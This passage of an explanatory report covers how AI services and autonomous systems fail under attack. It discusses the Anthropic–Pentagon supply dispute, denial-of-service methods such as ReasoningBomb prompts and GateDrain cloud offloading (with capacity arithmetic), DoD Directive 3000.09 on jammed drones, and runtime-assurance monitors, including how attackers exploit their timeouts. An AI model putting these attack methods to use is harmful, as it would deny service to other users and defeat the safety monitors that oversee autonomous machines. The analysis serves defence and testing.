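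A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a broader law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court responded to the argument that Claude has no remote "kill switch" by saying that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the law did not require a bad motive.

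The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered subversion and deceit, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The two courts disagreed more about the law than about the technology. According to the evidence in the California case, Anthropic could not have stopped an installed copy of Claude during an operation. The appeals court was concerned with later versions. Customers do depend on Anthropic for those, but a refusal would affect them more slowly, because a customer refused the next version can keep using the version it has. A new version could also contain an unwanted behaviour that appears only in rare situations, and tests might miss it, but the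 department would run the same risk with any other supplier.

During the dispute, the customers cut off access themselves. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of the president's order, and the Department of Homeland Security's leaders told staff to set up firewall blocks. The Defense Department gave its units up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost during the transition. 180 days is a long time to depend on a supplier considered a security risk, and it gives a rough idea of how hard it is to replace a model once other systems have been built around it.

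Anthropic has withdrawn access from other customers. In its statement on the dispute, the company said it had cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party and given up several hundred million dollars in revenue. A customer who can use a model only through the supplier's computers has no technical protection against such a decision, whatever the reason.

### Making devices ask the cloud for help

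An adversary can also keep customers from using a hosted model by overloading it. Some systems divide recognition between a small model on the device and a large one in the cloud. A program called a gate sends an input to the cloud if the small model seems unlikely to handle it well. This saves time and money as long as most inputs are easy.

An attack called GateDrain reportedly raised the share of inputs that devices sent to the cloud from 46.3 to 99.9 per cent. This increased requests by a factor of about 2.2, but other users' slowest responses took between 2.26 and 12.8 times as long, so delay can grow much faster than traffic.

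Queueing explains the difference. Suppose a cloud server is normally busy for a share ρ of the time, and the attack affects a share s of the devices. The traffic then grows by a factor k:

k = 1 + (99.9/46.3 − 1) × s ≈ 1 + 1.16 s

For a single server with random arrivals and widely varying processing times, every response slows down by:

slowdown = (1 − ρ) / (1 − kρ)

The table shows the result for a server that is normally 60 per cent busy.

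| Share of devices attacked | Server load | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 1.2 times |
| 25% | 77% | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 95% | 7.6 times |
| 60% | over 100% | the queue keeps growing |

In this example, the reported range corresponds to an attack on between about 32 and 53 per cent of the devices. The real experiment may have used a quite different arrangement, but any queue behaves roughly this way near its limit. If the server had more spare capacity, with a normal load of 30 per cent, an attack on half the devices would slow responses by a factor of only 1.3.

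An adversary does not need to control the devices if altered inputs are enough to fool the gate. Each request then comes from a legitimate device and looks ordinary, so blocking known attackers does not help.

### Prompts that make a model reason too long

A language model keeps writing tokens until it produces a special end marker, so the person who writes the prompt can influence how long the answer is and how much it costs. This influence is much greater with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Attacks such as ReasoningBomb are designed to make them reason at great length. Gu and colleagues report that a single innocent-looking prompt triggered tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

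The extra tokens delay other users, whose requests share the same processors and memory. For example, a service that can write 10,000 tokens a second can give 20 ordinary answers a second if each takes 500 tokens. One prompt that triggers 20,000 tokens uses as much capacity as 40 of those answers.

If customers normally use 70 per cent of the service's capacity, 3,000 tokens a second are left. Nine such prompts a minute would use up that remainder. A filter that allows each user one request a second would let a single account send all nine.

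Limiting the length of each answer is the simplest defence. At 4,000 tokens per answer, the attacker needs 45 prompts a minute instead of nine. Unlike the detection limit in YOLO software, this limit reduces computation, because the model stops running once the answer ends.

A strict token limit also cuts off honest users with hard questions. If a problem needs 8,000 tokens of reasoning and the limit is 4,000, the user gets no answer, and the service has still generated 4,000 tokens. Gu and colleagues warn that such limits make a service less useful and less fair.

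A budget for each user is fairer. At 60,000 tokens an hour, each user could get 120 ordinary answers or three very long ones. An attacker would need 180 accounts to keep sending nine long prompts a minute, which is feasible if accounts are free and expensive if each must belong to a verified customer. But an honest user who gives the model long tasks, such as writing software, may run out of budget first.

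### Second links and distant copies

After the July outage, Brovdi called for more varied means of communication, and Dmitriev wanted local systems that work without the internet. Both remedies require backups that do not depend on the network that failed. Two Starlink terminals on one vehicle protect it against a broken antenna, but both would have lost their connection in July. A second satellite company or a chain of ground radios would have helped, provided that its traffic did not pass through Starlink's network.

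The spare link could be a slow radio that keeps the fleet under command without carrying video. If 24 boats each send 6 megabits of video a second, they need 144 megabits a second in total. Short commands and position reports might take 10 kilobits a second per boat, or 0.24 megabits a second for all 24. The operators would see much less, so the boats would need a simpler task that they could do safely without video. An enemy can also jam the spare link, and a ground radio may be easier to jam than Starlink.

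The Gulf strikes are a strong reason to keep a copy of data in another country, though some organisations may not be able to because the law requires them to keep their data at home. A customer who copies data once a night can lose up to a day's work. Continuous copying costs more, but the customer loses very little.

Distance also adds delay. Light in a glass fibre travels about 200,000 km a second, so a signal from the Gulf to a data centre 5,000 km away in Europe takes at least 50 milliseconds to go there and back. Someone paying for a taxi wouldn't notice that delay, but a vehicle that has to process each camera picture within 50 milliseconds would have no time left for the processing itself.

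A copy in another AWS region survives a drone strike on the first, but not the closure of the customer's AWS account or a fault in software that all the regions share. To protect against those, the customer needs a second supplier and has to keep its programs working with both.

### Reserved capacity and local models

A company that moves its work after an attack needs spare computers at the new site, when other affected companies may be moving their work too. Justin Copie, the head of an AWS partner company, told Haranas that people did not realise how scarce computing capacity for AI was. Paying in advance for reserved capacity solves this, but the reserved machines stand idle most of the time or run work that can be interrupted.

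Reserved capacity also protects against overload. If the language service described above sets aside 4,000 of its 10,000 tokens a second for emergency dispatchers, they can always get eight ordinary answers a second, however many long prompts other users send. Everyone else shares the remaining 6,000.

GateDrain's countermeasure had a serious drawback of this kind. It reportedly restored response times but rejected 52.1 per cent of legitimate requests from unauthenticated users, so the defence itself denied service, as the attacker had intended. The response times overstate how well the service worked because they exclude rejected requests.

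Whether that is acceptable depends on who the unauthenticated users are. If they send a fifth of all legitimate requests, the service turns away about 10 per cent of its legitimate work. If they send four-fifths, it turns away 42 per cent. An army can give every device a credential, so it might lose almost no legitimate requests, while a public service would lose many ordinary users. Authentication also works poorly if the adversary has fooled devices with valid credentials. Limiting the number of requests each device can send would deal with those devices more directly.

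A rejected device can still use its own small model. That model will be wrong more often, but for many tasks its answer is better than none. A local model also works if the link fails, a drone hits the data centre or the supplier closes the account, so it is the most general of these remedies.

A model's size determines what hardware can run it locally when the connection is lost. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on a laptop. At the same precision, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes and needs a large server. Small models can do narrow jobs well, such as guiding Ukrainian attack drones, but a small language model is a poor substitute for a large one on difficult analysis.

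An organisation with enough money can run a large model on its own servers, as the Pentagon does through its contractors. It then has to power, protect and repair the servers, which are a target if they are near a front. The model also becomes outdated unless somebody supplies replacements. A cheaper arrangement is to use the hosted model for everyday work and keep a smaller local one for essential tasks. Staff should use the local model regularly so that they know its limits before the link goes down.

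## The US rule for weapons that lose contact with their operator

When an armed drone loses its link to its operator, it can attack, keep searching or turn back, and someone has to choose which before it takes off. For the US armed forces, the main rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. It binds the whole department but, as Human Rights Watch (2023) points out, it does not bind the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

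### Which version applies

The Department of Defense issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, and requires a review every year. In early December the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version.

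The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had a clause on lost communications. It covered semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected, when they were on uncrewed platforms. Designers had to make sure that these weapons would not select and attack anything else if the link was degraded or lost. The 2023 version has no such clause. It mentions jamming and "communications degradation" only in its glossary, as possible causes of failure. Much of the old rule still follows from the 2023 definitions, but a reader has to piece it together.

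### When a weapon has to break off

The directive requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon uses force, but it doesn't define that phrase. A more concrete rule requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time, an area and other limits that match its commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

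A jammed weapon cannot get input from its operator, so it must stop if it can no longer stay within its limits. It may continue without contact if it can still do what its commander intended.

The directive also does not define "terminate" for an aircraft in flight. The drone could fly home, circle, or dive into an empty field, and these options pose different risks to people in any houses below.

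The directive also does not treat stopping as the safest response in every case. Its glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and explicitly states that this does not mean avoiding all risk "by never engaging targets". A weapon that aborted whenever it was jammed would therefore be more cautious than the directive requires.

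Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator, also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again from three before the forces field them. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the general rule on breaking off an attack.

Some defensive weapons are exempt from the review, including supervised systems that protect a base from a sudden mass attack. The exemption depends on an operator who can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The directive lets these weapons work over a network, some distance from the base they defend, so a jammer could cut off that supervision. It does not specify whether a weapon that loses supervision must hold its fire. This gap seems more serious than the missing clause for drones, because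 an enemy who sends a mass attack is likely to jam at the same time.

### Three jammed drones

Suppose a jammer cuts the links between three armed drones and their operators. One has locked on to a target its operator chose, one starts looking for a new target, and one turns back toward its base.

| Behaviour after losing the link | Semi-autonomous weapon | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes the attack on the chosen target | Allowed | Allowed |
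| Looks for a new target | Allowed only within a specific group of targets that the operator selected | Allowed if the weapon has the required approval and stays within its limits |
| Flies home | Allowed | Allowed |

The clearest case is a weapon that loses contact while finishing an attack. The directive lists terminal guidance among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, as long as an operator decides what to attack. It also puts "fire and forget" missiles in this class, so a weapon doesn't have to be recallable to qualify. If a bus pulls up beside the target in the last few seconds, nobody can call off a drone that has lost contact.

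Applying the rule takes judgement when the drone may no longer be following the same object. If a tank disappears behind a house and the tracker picks up a tractor on the other side, the drone is attacking something that no operator selected. The 2023 definition covers weapons "intended to only engage" selected targets, so one such failure would not make the drone an autonomous weapon, but the designers must make these failures acceptably rare. They have to decide how unsure the tracker can be before the drone breaks off its attack, and the directive gives no figure.

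Whether the drone may attack a new target depends almost entirely on the term "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not every tank of a particular model. If the operator marked a column of ten tanks, a semi-autonomous drone may switch from the first to the second, but it may not attack tanks outside the column.

Noah Tan describes a harder case in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. Tan thinks hunting for the tanks one by one would arguably break the chain of human judgement, and wants the Pentagon to clarify the definition.

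The distances support Tan's doubts. A tank moving at 30 km/h can travel 10 km in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres around its old position. A drone may recognise a tank on camera, but it can hardly determine whether that tank belonged to the formation. The drone would therefore be searching for a type of vehicle, which does not count as a group under the directive. An operator with a working link could look at the video and choose again, but if the link is lost, the safer reading is that a semi-autonomous drone has to break off.

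A drone with a search mode that switches on only under jamming still needs the senior review, even if an operator controls it nearly all the time. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those without "any modes of operation" in which they are intended to work autonomously.

An approved autonomous drone may search without a link to its operator. If its commander allowed it 20 minutes inside a certain area, it must stop when the time is up or when it can't stay inside the area. It is not publicly known whether any American weapon has such an approval. Lawfare quotes a 2019 congressional report as saying that no weapon was known to have gone through the review, and DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Defense Department as "largely unforthcoming" on the subject. Tan believes the US military does not currently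 authorise offensive weapons of this kind, though it has not directly said that it doesn't use them.

A drone that flies home after losing contact uses no force, so it breaks no rule on engagements. It may regain its link outside the jammed area, and the operator can then send it back with new instructions. However, it needs working navigation to get home, and a drone built for one-way attacks may have no safe way to land with a live warhead. The enemy has also succeeded in protecting the target, at least for now. The directive leaves commanders and designers to weigh these benefits and drawbacks.

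A fibre-optic drone may fall outside these rules, because the directive excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided weapons. The exclusion probably does not cover a drone whose software takes over when the fibre snaps.

### Testing against an enemy who adapts

The directive requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Its list of enemy actions that cause failure includes jamming, spoofing and decoys, so a test with clear radio links would not be enough. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour, run repeated cyber tests and confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the weapon's autonomy software with new data.

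Testing continues after the first operational trials. When developers change the software, testers check that the change has not weakened critical safety features and look for new operating states. The switch from normal control to a lost-link mode is a change of state, so a new behaviour under jamming could require further trials. The service that owns the weapon must also monitor whether field conditions have changed enough to call for more testing.

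The rule gives no figure for how much jamming a weapon must withstand or for the maximum rate of wrong attacks. It leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to set "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability."

A strict threshold would take many test flights to verify. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 100 jammed drones attacks the wrong target, testers would need 299 independent flights with no wrong attack. If the true rate were one in 100, the chance of seeing no wrong attack in n flights would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5 per cent at n = 299. The result would hold only for the kinds of jamming and terrain tested, and it could become outdated if an enemy changed tactics.

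The Pentagon may soon have less capacity to test these weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), its 2026 budget request proposed cutting its operational testing office by two-thirds. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June would make the same office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work against adaptive adversaries.

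### Should jamming stop the attack?

The main objection to a strict fallback is that an enemy could defeat the weapon with a cheap jammer. The White House comes closest to making this objection. Its memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on. The memorandum's emphasis on contract clauses suggests that it is aimed mainly at suppliers such as Anthropic. But the updated directive has to be consistent with this policy, and a weapon that always stops when jammed lets an adversary disable it.

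The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that some senior military and defence leaders have said the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat who served in the Marines, worries about the opposite danger. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after such an incident, which gives adversaries a reason to cause one by manipulating "hastily fielded systems". The letter does not mention jamming, but jamming is an easy way to manipulate a drone that starts searching for targets whenever its link fails.

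An enemy who can trigger the search by jamming can wait until the drone is over a town, where its selections are more likely to be wrong than an average error rate suggests. Suppose the drone's software recognises 90 per cent of military vehicles and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian ones for military. Near the front, with ten military vehicles for every civilian one, about one in 900 of its selections would be wrong. On a road into a town, with 100 civilian vehicles for every military one, more than half would be wrong.

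The department responds to such worries by saying that people remain in control. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an official as saying that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive neither uses that phrase nor requires a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed this out about the 2012 version, and it is also true of the 2023 version. The official also said that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, which may settle who answers for a wrong attack but doesn't help to prevent one.

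The White House memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An operator loses that ability when the link goes down. The department will find it hard to meet both requirements with one rule for every jammed weapon.

Gallego asked how the department was balancing rapid adoption against enemy manipulation. He does not propose a ban or a rule that every jammed weapon must stop. Human Rights Watch goes further, calling for a treaty, national law that includes prohibitions as well as regulations, and limits on the use of the waiver. A treaty could weaken the argument from competition if rivals joined and complied, but it would not stop them from jamming.

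Both sides have a good case, but for different drones. Forcing a drone to abandon its attack on a tank its operator has already chosen sacrifices a lot of military value for little protection. Letting a drone search on its own near civilians is much harder to justify, especially since armies can often keep contact by other means, such as fibre or relays. Searching is easier to justify at sea or over empty country, where there are fewer things to hit by mistake.

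The directive already permits a middle course, in which an operator chooses a second target before launch, such as a bridge at known coordinates, for the drone to attack if it loses contact. The weapon remains semi-autonomous because a person has selected both targets. This works well only for targets that don't move, and the operator still can't see whether people are crossing the bridge.

The Senate committee's draft would require a way for operators to intervene or end an attack, and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, according to the Arms Control Association. Nobody can take manual control of a drone by radio while its link is jammed, so if the draft becomes law in that form, the department will still have to decide whether a jammed drone must stop.

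### The European Union's rule for civilian systems

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, takes a different approach. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure, to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible measures. The systems must also resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The article's examples are mostly attacks on data and models, and do not include jamming.

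Article 15 has no equivalent of the US rule on when a weapon must stop or ask its operator, and it doesn't require testing against an enemy who adapts. But it is law, and companies that break it face fines, whereas the US directive is internal policy that the department can rewrite.

As adopted in 2024, the Act would have applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to those built into regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, respectively. Anyone who has to comply should check the amended text for the current dates.

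The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. If a company sells the same drone software to an army and a police force, the Act does not cover the army's use, but Article 15 may apply to the police's use if it counts as high-risk. Robotaxis are also mostly outside Article 15, because the EU regulates car safety through separate laws. The Commission must take Article 15 into account when it writes new rules under those laws, but the article does not bind carmakers directly.

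## Backup controllers and monitors for safe failure

Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to break off an attack when it can't stay within its limits, but engineers have to work out how a machine detects that moment and what it does next. Their best-developed method is runtime assurance, which repeats the same cycle many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as speeding up.
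2. A monitor combines the proposal with the machine's measured position and speed, and predicts where the action would lead.
3. If a simple, verified backup controller could still bring the machine to safety from there, the switch lets the proposal through.
4. If it couldn't, or if no proposal arrives in time, the switch hands control to the backup.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the monitor needs no information about how the learned controller works. The safety proof covers only the other parts of the system, so a company can retrain its model without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues add that the main controller must still deserve some confidence. With a very poor one, the system would be safe but would get little done.

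The backup can be simple because it doesn't have to do the same job as the learned controller, a point that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental. A robotaxi's backup only has to stop the car, not take the passenger home.

### The last moment to brake

Hobbs and colleagues count a state as safe only if the controller can keep obeying the safety rules from then on. These states are a smaller set than those that break no rule now. For example, a car travelling at 100 miles an hour towards a wall two feet away has not hit anything yet, but its state is unsafe because braking cannot stop it in time.

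For a car heading towards an obstacle, the boundary of the safe set is easy to calculate. At speed v, with brakes that slow it by a metres per second every second, the car can still stop if its distance d from the obstacle satisfies:

d ≥ v² / 2a

At 15 m/s (54 km/h) and 6 m/s², that distance is 18.75 metres.

The switch has to happen before the car crosses this boundary, because after that the backup can't prevent a collision. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second and finds the car 20 metres from the obstacle. The car can still stop, so a monitor that tests only whether it can stop now would let it drive on. By the next check the car is 18.5 metres away, and even with full braking it hits the obstacle at about 6 km/h. If the switch happens at 10 metres, the car hits at about 37 km/h.

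The monitor therefore has to assume that the learned controller will do the worst it can before the next check. If the car can accelerate at 3 m/s², it could reach 15.3 m/s by then, and stopping would take 21 metres from its current position, so the switch has to act at that distance.

This works only if the car can brake as hard as the formula assumes. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 28 metres to stop, so if it starts braking 21 metres from the obstacle, it hits it at 27 km/h. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real machine deviates significantly from that model. Engineers can assume the worst road conditions instead, but the car will then brake earlier than necessary on dry roads.

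### From Simplex to the F-16

Lui Sha and colleagues developed this method in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture, which let engineers try out new control software while keeping proven software ready to take over. It was later used in flight control and spacecraft, according to *GURU* (2026), which applies it to teams of learned agents.

ASTM International, a standards body, turned the idea into a standard practice for aircraft, F3269. It published the first version in 2017 for drones and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. The standard covers functions too complex to verify in the usual way, such as those performed by learned models. It gives manufacturers and regulators an agreed structure, but a manufacturer still has to show that its own backup works.

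Since the autumn of 2014, the F-16 fighter has carried a system of this kind called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), although this one supervises a human pilot rather than a learned controller. When Auto GCAS predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The aircraft had been falling at more than 900 feet a second, so a further delay of about three seconds would probably have been fatal.

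This is good evidence that an automatic takeover can work in service, but weaker evidence that it would work during an attack, because nobody was interfering with the aircraft's sensors or computer.

### A car whose pictures arrive late

If the car's perception is late by a time τ, the car travels a distance of vτ before it starts to brake. The safe distance becomes:

d ≥ vτ + v² / 2a

A delay of 2.5 seconds, the average in the SlowPerception projector tests, adds 37.5 metres and brings the total stopping distance to 56.25 metres. If an obstacle appears 40 metres ahead, the car begins to brake 2.5 metres from it and hits it at about 50 km/h.

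A timeout limits this loss. If the backup starts braking whenever the newest processed picture is more than 0.2 seconds old, the delay adds only 3 metres, and the car stops within 21.75 metres, 18 metres short of the same obstacle. The timeout depends only on the picture's age, so it works equally well against an attack, a software fault and an overheated processor.

The timer has to keep measuring the age of the newest result. A check made only on arrival could miss a delay, because the car keeps using each result until the next one replaces it. Under the SlowTrack attack, for example, the pipeline in the TrackShield tests took 0.18 seconds per picture. Each result would pass a check on arrival but be 0.36 seconds old by the time the next one was ready.

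*Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025) describes an aircraft planner that builds a timeout into every plan. Each plan follows a normal flight path until a switch time, then a backup path. The backup path has to end in a set of states where the backup controller can keep the aircraft indefinitely. If the planning computer stalls, the aircraft can continue with the last plan that passed the check, which takes it onto the backup path without a new decision.

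### What the timeout gives an attacker

A timeout makes it harder for an attacker to crash a car but easier to stop it. In the TrackShield tests, the software normally took about 40 milliseconds to process a picture, so a result would be up to 80 milliseconds old before the next one replaced it. An attacker would have to slow the software by a factor of 2.5 to push that age past 0.2 seconds and trigger the stop, and by a factor of about 31 to reach 2.5 seconds. The SlowTrack attack slowed the software by a factor of 4.5 on that computer, which is more than enough to trigger the stop but far too little to cause the 2.5-second delay.

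The timeout is a strong defence against an attacker who wants to cause a crash, but it achieves most of what an attacker who wants to block the road is after, because it stops the vehicle. Robotaxis that wait for remote staff have a similar weakness. A work cap helps because it makes even a small slowdown harder to cause.

Timeouts also go off by accident. At 25 pictures a second, each car processes 90,000 an hour, so if one picture in a million is late for harmless reasons, each car makes a false stop about every 11 hours of driving. A fleet of 3,000 cars would make 270 an hour. Doubling the limit to 0.4 seconds would prevent some of these stops, but a car would travel 3 metres further before stopping in a real emergency. Harmless delays are most likely at crowded junctions, where the software has most to process and a sudden stop is least desirable.

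The car could also brake gently at first, slowing at 2 m/s² for one second after the timeout and braking fully only if no fresh picture has arrived by then. A false alarm would then slow the car by only 2 m/s. In a real emergency, however, its stopping distance would rise from 21.75 metres to about 31, so it should brake gently only if the last good picture showed at least that much clear road. A pedestrian could still have stepped out after that picture was taken.

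### Guardrails on a fighter jet

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight test of a runtime assurance system called Guardrails. The test took place in September 2024 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for experiments.

Guardrails repeatedly simulates its backup manoeuvre, a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, from the aircraft's current state. It then calculates h, the smallest margin that the manoeuvre would leave before any limit. Instead of switching all at once, it mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

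command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the system intervenes. In the car example, h would be the distance left over after braking. With β = 0.1 per metre, the backup would have 5 per cent of the control when h is 30 metres, half at 7 metres and all of it at zero.

The pilot deliberately flew at the limits, which included an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a geofence (a boundary on the map) and a maximum load of 4 g. Guardrails passed all 14 test points in five flights. That is encouraging, although a system that failed one time in 20 would also pass all 14 about half the time.

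The flights also revealed some faults. The load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real aircraft responded differently from the simplified model. The guardrails activated rather far above the altitude floor, and the aircraft bounced gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a limit. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The model leaves out wind and treats the aircraft as a single point.

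A human flew the aircraft in all of these tests, although Singletary and colleagues also present Guardrails as a supervisor for AI pilots. The pilot gave hostile commands, but nothing corrupted the aircraft's measurements of its own position and height. The reported tests included no jamming, so they show that Guardrails can contain a bad controller, but not whether it can handle bad sensor data.

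### Learned controllers under supervision

There is less evidence on learned controllers. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes an American programme that adds runtime assurance to neural networks that control spacecraft. Space suits this approach because a spacecraft's motion is easier to predict than traffic.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) comes closer to the problem of disruption. The researchers fed random faults into the high-level commands that set a simulated car's lane and speed. A monitor that only kept the car safe on the road was not enough to keep it on its mission, so they added a second check on whether each command made sense for the journey.

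They ran a small trial to test whether this depended on the source of the commands, using an existing neural network trained for motorway driving. They did not retrain it, and translated its five actions (left, right, faster, slower and do nothing) into target lanes and speeds. The network alone did not solve the benchmark. This is weak evidence about learned drivers in general, because the network had not been trained for this task. But it supports the researchers' argument that a mission needs its own check, whatever produces the commands.

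The study tested wrong commands, but not jamming or late images. No public test seems to have jammed the sensors or delayed the computer of a learned controller that had runtime assurance. The distances for the car with a timeout are therefore only calculated, and nobody appears to have checked them under attack.

### When the backup needs the jammed sensor

A backup is useless if the attack that triggers it also removes the information it needs. The table compares four common ones.

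| Backup | What it needs to know | Attack that can remove this |
|---|---|---|
| Car brakes in its lane | Wheel speed | Hard to remove from outside the car |
| Car pulls over | The road beside it | Blinding the camera or lidar |
| Drone flies home | Its position | Jamming satellite navigation |
| Drone descends where it is | Its tilt and height | A microwave pulse, or sound at close range |

Braking in the lane is the hardest backup to disable, but it leaves the car in the worst place, the middle of traffic. Engineers can rank several backups so that the car pulls over if it can still detect the kerb and brakes in its lane if it can't.

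The monitor needs sensors too. If they become less accurate, it has to add their possible error to the safe distance. Take a drone that must stay behind a geofence and flies at 50 m/s. Its turning radius at a bank angle φ is:

R = v² / (g tan φ)

At a 45-degree bank, the drone's turning radius is about 255 metres, so a drone flying straight at the fence has to start turning at least that far away. If a jammer cuts off satellite navigation and the drone relies on a cheap motion sensor with an error of 0.01 m/s², its position estimate could be wrong by 1.8 km after ten minutes. It then has to turn when its estimated distance from the fence is about 2 km. The jammer has made a wide strip of permitted airspace unusable, even though the drone breaks no rule.

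Spoofing is more dangerous than jamming here. A drone can widen its margin when it detects that it has lost its position, but an undetected false position does not trigger that response, and the proof no longer applies to the drone's actual location.

Overload can also disable the monitor if the monitor shares a computer with the perception software. The monitor has to finish its predictions within a fixed time, so it needs its own processor, or at least reserved processor time. A second copy of the same software is a weak backup, because an input that stalls one copy will probably stall the other. *GURU* cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern is faults common to all identical copies and the established defence is a backup of a different design.

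### Switching back and forth

Once a backup moves the machine away from danger, the monitor may return control to the learned controller. If that controller repeats its mistake, control can switch back and forth indefinitely. The gradual mixing in Guardrails avoids abrupt switches, but the bouncing near the altitude limits had the same cause. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced it by giving the backup more authority, but they chose to leave the pilot more control.

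The usual remedy is to set stricter conditions for returning control to the main controller than for handing it to the backup. The car might start braking when it has no distance to spare, but resume normal driving only when it has 10 metres to spare and images have arrived on time for ten seconds.

This helps an attacker who can repeat the disruption. A delay just long enough to trigger the timeout, repeated every ten seconds, would keep the car on its backup controller continuously, even though the attacker was active for little more than 2 per cent of the time. After a few such episodes the car should probably park, which would at least end the dangerous stopping and starting.

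### Tasks with no safe stop

The definition of the safe set requires a backup that works indefinitely, which some machines don't have. An aircraft, for example, can use the turn in Guardrails to stay away from a boundary only while it has fuel. The delay is useful if somebody can restore the link or find a runway in that time.

Other machines must keep running. A nuclear reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, so switching off a faulty cooling controller doesn't make the plant safe. The backup has to be a second controller that keeps the coolant moving, perhaps less efficiently. According to *GURU*, the US nuclear regulator expects physics-based models, not learned ones, in roles that matter for safety. That is sensible, because a backup that has to run for days needs much more verification than one that only applies the brakes.

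### Testing the fallback by causing the failure

Engineers can test a fallback by deliberately causing the fault. They would delay the car's pictures by 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 2.5 seconds, and measure when the brakes come on and where the car stops. They would repeat this with one sensor blinded at a time, then restore the pictures to see how the car returns to normal driving.

Testers also have to run the car with no fault to count false stops, and this test takes the longest. To show with 95 per cent confidence that false stops happen less than once in 1,000 hours, they have to drive the car for about 3,000 hours without one.

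*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), which the US National Academies wrote for the Air Force, advises testers to attack the availability of an AI component as well as its integrity and confidentiality. It also recommends using a simulated attack to make the model fail and checking that the monitor detects the failure.

This advice only just covers jamming and overload. The Academies define "AI corruption" to include denying or degrading the use of a system, and their examples include a destroyed sensor and fog. They also note that traditional threats, such as denial of service, often outweigh the new ones. But most of their detail is about poisoned training data, hidden triggers and deceptive inputs, and the simulated attack they propose for testing the monitor is a hidden trigger.

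### What SABER tests

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is now trying to make such tests routine. Its SABER programme is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack military vehicles and drones that use machine learning. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model" and that testers had to consider the whole pipeline.

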